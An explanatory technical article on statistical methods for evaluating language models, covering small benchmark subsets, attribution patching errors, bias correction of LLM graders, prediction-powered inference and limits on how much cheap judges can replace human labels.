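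Their comparison of methods shows why a benchmark designer should measure errors in scores separately from errors in ranking. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling but could detect a slightly smaller gap between models, 3.7 points against 4.4. The confidence intervals for those two gaps overlap, so this is only weak evidence that Anchor Points ranks models better. But one would expect this pattern if its errors shift many models' scores in the same direction.

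The detectable gap is also easier to interpret than a rank correlation. With ten questions, Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the detectable gap was 6 points on both. The models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA. When more pairs of models have similar scores, errors of the same size reverse the order of more pairs.

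Many practical comparisons are between models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 instruction-tuned models of similar size. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order a pair correctly 80% of the time, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. They conclude that the ordering of these pairs is "not likely to be preserved", which overstates the problem, because a chance below 80% can still be above 50%. If the errors are normal, a subset that correctly orders 80% of pairs 5 points apart will correctly order about two thirds of pairs 2.5 points apart.

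The 80% figure is a convention from experiment planning. A developer about to replace a good model with an apparently better one may want 95%, which requires a gap nearly twice as large.

Yauney and colleagues' result for GPQA looks better than it is because the subset overlaps with the questions it is compared with. They split each benchmark in half, chose the subset from one half, and usually compared it with that same half. For GPQA this half has only 224 questions, so a subset of 200 contains almost all of them. This overlap alone reduces the error to a third of what the usual formula for independent questions would give. When they also tested the subsets on the other half of each benchmark, the detectable gap barely changed for the three large benchmarks but rose more for GPQA.

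Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose questions for each model individually. Their program uses the past answers of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives a new model the questions most informative about its ability, choosing harder ones as the model does better. On MMLU, this predicted models' ranks on another benchmark better than random sampling did, with a fiftieth of the questions.

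The result is an ability score instead of a percentage, so subtracting the full-benchmark accuracy from it would be meaningless. To calculate limits of agreement, a developer could first use the estimated ability to predict the chance of a correct answer on every question in the benchmark. Averaging those chances gives a predicted accuracy that can be compared with the real one.

### When a few errors are enormous

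The errors of a random subset are roughly normal, but those of other approximations can be very uneven. One example comes from research on how language models work internally. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a prompt, replace one component's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes. A component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words. Testing every component is slow because each one needs its own run.

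Attribution patching quickly estimates the same effects. It calculates how quickly the model's preference would change if each component's output changed very slightly, then multiplies that rate by the size of the change that patching would make. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all the components. The method assumes that the effect is linear, so its estimates are inaccurate where the true relation is curved. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced it in 2023 and compared it with activation patching on GPT-2, a small language model. The approximation worked well for small parts of the network, such as attention heads, but badly for larger ones.

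*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports an illustration with GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another.

An invented example shows how a few large errors affect the limits of agreement. Suppose a network has 100 components, and the exact effect is higher than the estimate by 20 units for four of them and by about 0.2 for the other 96. The four account for 80% of the total error. The bias (exact minus estimate) is 1.0 and s is 3.9, so the limits are −6.6 and 8.6.

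The limits describe none of the components well, even though 96 of the 100 differences lie between them, almost exactly as many as one would expect from a normal distribution. They are far too wide for those 96, and the other four differences exceed the upper limit by more than 11 units. The bias is also five times the typical difference. A histogram would make the problem obvious. Reporting the median difference and listing the components with the largest errors would be more informative, especially if the same components have large errors on every prompt.

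Zhang and colleagues use this structure to correct the estimates. For a single prompt, they measure the exact effects of 256 neurons in each layer they study. They choose 64 of these to cover the whole range of estimated effects, take the median of their errors, and add it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They choose the other 192 from the neurons with the largest estimated effects, where a big error is most likely. On the model Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 such neurons per layer, this reduced the average absolute error on three language tasks by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

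Using the median matters because a few very large errors can distort the mean. On one of the three tasks, working out who a sentence refers to, correcting by the median of the 64 errors reduced the average error by 17%, while correcting by their mean reduced it by only 5%. The 64 neurons also have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the correction from the neurons with the largest estimated effects, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine tests.

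To estimate each component's average effect over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measure some components exactly on earlier prompts and add each one's average error to its later estimates. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on a task about completing factual statements. But with one model, Qwen2.5, it increased the error by 52% on the task about who a sentence refers to. They had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors there may have differed from its errors on other prompts.

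These corrections aren't always necessary. In a smaller comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to less than 2% of the total size of the effects. Plain attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds per layer, compared with 53 to 125 seconds for measuring every neuron. Checking the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important ones, with or without the correction. That is enough for choosing which neurons to study next, but a researcher who wants to report the size of a particular neuron's effect should measure that neuron exactly.

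## Correcting a cheap evaluation with a few reference measurements

A few exact measurements can improve other cheap methods besides attribution patching. In 1986 Bland and Altman remarked that if a new method has a consistent bias, "we can adjust for it by subtracting" the average difference from its readings. (This works when the difference is candidate minus reference. For their peak flow data, which ran the other way, it would double the bias.)

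### Single scores and averages

Suppose a language-model grader scores essays from 0 to 100. On 200 essays that people have also scored, its bias is 6 points and the standard deviation of the differences, s, is 12. As with the peak flow meters, subtracting the bias centres the limits of agreement on zero but doesn't narrow them. They become ±23.5 points, so the corrected score for one essay can still be more than 20 points from the human score.

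Over 10,000 new essays of the same kind, the individual errors nearly cancel, so the corrected average will probably be within 1.7 points of the average that human raters would have given. Most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the bias. The bias estimate has a standard error of 12/√200, or 0.85 points, which only more human scores can reduce.

The new essays have to be of the same kind as those used to estimate the bias. If the grader scores weak essays 10 points too high and strong ones 2 points too high, its average bias on an equal mix is 6 points. Subtracting 6 gives the right average for another equal mix, but an average 4 points too low for a class of strong essays.

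To narrow the limits for single scores, a developer has to know which items the grader misjudges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a grader's hidden score for an answer as a multiple of the human hidden score plus contributions from features such as length. The method estimates these contributions from a small set of human labels and removes them. If a grader favours long answers, for example, the correction lowers the scores of long answers more than those of short ones. This reduces s as well as the bias, because the features predict part of the item-specific disagreement. With six language-model graders and two benchmarks, the corrected ratings agreed better with human ratings. The correction does not remove disagreement unrelated to the measured features.

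### Corrections that do not carry over

For yes/no graders, a developer can correct the reported rate by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the grader with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, it corrects a reported rate of 81.5% to 90%, the true rate. Subtracting a constant could not correct the rate for every system, because the grader's bias depends on the true rate.

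The formula works only if the TPR and FPR are right for the system under test. In the earlier safety example, attacks on systems A and B both succeeded 50% of the time, but the judge's estimates were 46% for A and 60% for B. Correcting B's estimate with the TPR and FPR measured on A gives (0.60 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 73%, which increases the error from 10 percentage points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that dividing by TPR − FPR causes this amplification. A weaker judge has a smaller TPR − FPR, which amplifies any mismatch more. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Sharing one correction between the two models there produced a confident verdict in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between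 models before sharing a correction, but adds that finding no difference isn't enough. Systems A and B illustrate why, since TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both.

A judge's error rates can differ between systems even when the judge doesn't know which system it is judging. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies judges that read the record of an agent's steps and decide whether the agent completed its task. The paper cites an analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that takes many steps to succeed will therefore seem worse than it is.

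In a simulation with four agents, a correction that used the same judge error rates for all of them was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 runs. When Ameur and colleagues estimated the error rates separately by record length, task type and amount of tool use, the average error was 19 points with 600 human labels and 8 points with 4,800. Having people check a random 12% of the episodes kept the average error at about 2 points. The simulated judge's errors depend on the records by design, so these results show how badly a shared correction can fail but not how often it does.

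Moving a correction from one task to another carries the same risk. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, then adjusted those probabilities to match the observed frequencies. Adjustments fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another, compared with 9% for adjustments fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. The comparison slightly favours the local labels, because the transferred adjustment had two parameters that could be wrong and the local one had only one. But Afrin and Shihab also proved that no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new task without labels from that task or an assumption about how the tasks are related.

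### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way of combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate an average score:

1. Score N items with the candidate method and take the average.
2. Draw n other items at random from the same population, score them with both methods, and calculate the bias.
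3. Subtract the bias from the average in step 1.

The result is

estimate = (average of X over the N items) − (average of D over the n items),

and, because the two sets of items are separate, their variances add:

variance ≈ Var(X)/N + s²/n.

The bias and s are the same as in a Bland-Altman analysis, and s²/n is the squared standard error of the bias. An investigator who has compared the methods on a random sample of items therefore needs only the cheap scores for the other items to make the correction. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

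Suppose the essay grader's scores and the human scores both have an SD of 20, and the differences between them have an SD of 12. With only the 200 human scores, the standard error of the average is 20/√200, or 1.41 points. Adding the grader's scores for 10,000 other essays gives the corrected average a variance of 400/10,000 + 144/200, or 0.76, and a standard error of 0.87 points. Matching that precision with human scores alone would take 400/0.76, or about 526, essays.

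This calculation needs fewer assumptions than the limits of agreement do. The differences needn't be normally distributed. The bias can vary with the quality or length of the essay, because a random sample will contain about the same mixture of essays as the rest. But the sample does have to be random. If people score only the essays that are easiest to mark, the bias on those essays may not apply to the others. The developer also shouldn't have tuned the grader on the 200 essays, because that would make s look too small. Random errors in the human scores increase s but do no other harm. If the human scorers are consistently too generous, the corrected average will be too high by the same amount.

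### What correlation is good for

Adding poor predictions can make the estimate worse. If s were 25 in the essay example, the standard error would be 1.78 points, compared with 1.41 for the human scores alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by multiplying the cheap scores by a coefficient, λ:

estimate = (average of Y over the n items) + λ × (average of X over the N items − average of X over the n items).

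Setting λ = 1 gives the previous estimate, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The two averages of X have the same expected value, so the term in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, and any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. The term adjusts for chance in which items were sampled. If the grader scores the 200 essays 3 points lower on average than the other 10,000, the sample people scored is probably slightly weak, and the estimate should go up.

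The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(X, Y) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(X)].

In the example, s² = 400 + 400 − 2 Cov(X, Y) = 144, so the covariance is 328 and the correlation, r, is 328/400, or 0.82. The best λ is 0.80, which reduces the standard error from 0.87 to 0.83. The 200 human scores are now worth 587. In general, each human score is worth

1 / (1 − (1 − π)r²)

human scores, where π is the share of all the cheaply scored items that people also scored. The table applies this to other correlations, with the same SDs and numbers of essays.

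| Correlation | s | Worth of 200 human scores, λ = 1 | Worth of 200 human scores, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 1,667 | 1,736 |
| 0.82 | 12.0 | 526 | 587 |
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 196 | 265 |
| 0.20 | 25.3 | 123 | 208 |

Even a grader with a correlation of 0.20 does no harm here. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same few human scores, so the guarantee that the tuned version is never worse holds only in large samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on 1,596 satellite-based predictions of deforestation in the Amazon. As expected, when they treated most regions as already labelled, leaving few with only a prediction, the untuned method did worse than the labels alone, and the tuned method did better than both.

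Correlation is a poor measure of agreement because it ignores bias and scale and depends on how much the items vary. These faults don't matter when human scores are used to correct the average. The human scores remove the bias, and λ corrects the scale. A caliper that doubles every skinfold thickness can't directly replace an accurate one, but it works just as well here because λ is about one half.

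The correlation's dependence on the spread of the items is appropriate here. In the first example of this effect, both methods had error SDs of 5, and the correlation was 0.94 for a set of varied answers and 0.50 for a set of similar ones. With unlimited cheap scores, each human score is as informative as 8.8 human scores used alone in the varied set, but only 1.3 in the similar set. With 200 human scores, the standard error is about the same in both sets, at 0.49 and 0.43 points. The grader saves less work on similar answers because people need to score fewer of them to estimate their average.

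A developer with a yes/no grader could use either this method or the Rogan–Gladen formula with error rates measured on the system under test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out when prediction-powered methods have the smaller variance in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In Fiedler's simulations, the tuned method remained reliable with weak judges, while the Rogan–Gladen formula became unstable.

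### How many human scores to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around to plan a study. In a two-stage design, a language model rates all N items and people then rate a random n of them. If the investigator wants the precision of n* human ratings, the number needed is

n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²).

To match the precision of 200 human ratings when r² = 0.7, the investigator needs 65 human ratings if the model rates 2,000 items and 93 if it rates 400. The number never falls below n*(1 − r²), which is 200 × 0.3 = 60 here, however many items the model rates. The formula assumes that the investigator has converted the model's ratings into predictions of the human ones, for example with the best λ.

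r² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will collect too few human ratings. If r² turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 ratings would be worth only about 126 ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low r². The framework also treats human ratings as correct, which Kim acknowledges is often doubtful in medicine.

People can concentrate on the items that the model rates badly, but a simple random sample is usually good enough. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where r² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195 ratings, but that plan puts most of the human effort where it is least useful. Rating the same share of both groups would take about 101, so the best plan needs only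 around 7% fewer ratings. Ameur and colleagues found a similarly small benefit, with uniform random checking giving a variance only about 8% above the best possible.

### Why the saving is often less than twofold

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, cheap scores can at most double the effective number of human labels. The theorem covers yes/no scores and randomly chosen items. It assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. Then r², the squared correlation between the cheap and human scores, is at most 0.5. Even with unlimited cheap scores, an unbiased method that uses only the two sets of scores can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), which is at most two.

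An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. Of all judges that make 100 mistakes, the most useful one rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. The 800 answers it accepts are all right, so labeling them would add no information. Half of the 200 answers it rejects are wrong, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The variance of the true scores is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the variance left after accounting for the judge's verdicts is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Each human label combined with the verdicts therefore gives as much precision as 0.09/0.05, or 1.8, labels without them.

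High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that rejected a random 10% of this model's answers would judge about 82% of them correctly and have no bias, but its verdicts would carry no information about which answers are correct. Even when the judge is accurate, a developer can't safely skip the human labels. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, in place of the answer key. This scrambled the ranking of the ten best models, because a model that is better than the judge disagrees with it more often.

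Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving from the correlation between judged and true scores. On MMLU, the saving stayed below twofold, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to twofold for some models but never reached it. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each MMLU answer, instead of a yes/no verdict, consistently increased the saving, but the saving exceeded twofold only for models weaker than the judge.

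The condition fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and on benchmarks where even the best models get most questions wrong. If a model is right on 30% of questions and the judge is right about 90% of both its correct and its incorrect answers, each human label combined with the judge's scores gives as much precision as about 2.5 human labels alone. The limit therefore matters most for benchmarks that the newest models have nearly mastered and that are as hard to grade as to answer.

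Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, report larger savings from combining several signals, including judges' scores, comparisons with other models' answers, the model's stated confidence and disagreement between judges. They estimate accuracy separately for each group of questions, such as those at one difficulty level, and give each signal its own coefficient in each group. The formula for the saving is unchanged, except that r² now measures how well all the signals together predict the true scores within the group. On eight benchmarks, the method was between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient as using the true labels alone. These gains can exceed the twofold limit because that limit applies to a single judge no better than the model.

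Automatic ratings can also help predict results for individual prompts, which subtracting an average bias can't do. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn which skills each prompt requires and which skills each model is good at, then uses a small set of human labels to learn how much people care about each skill. With as little as 10% of the human labels, the method recovered model rankings for separate categories of prompt. It also predicted the average scores of new models without any human labels for those models. This prediction assumes that the automatic raters misjudge new models in the same way as old ones, which was not true of the judges Fiedler tested on biology questions.
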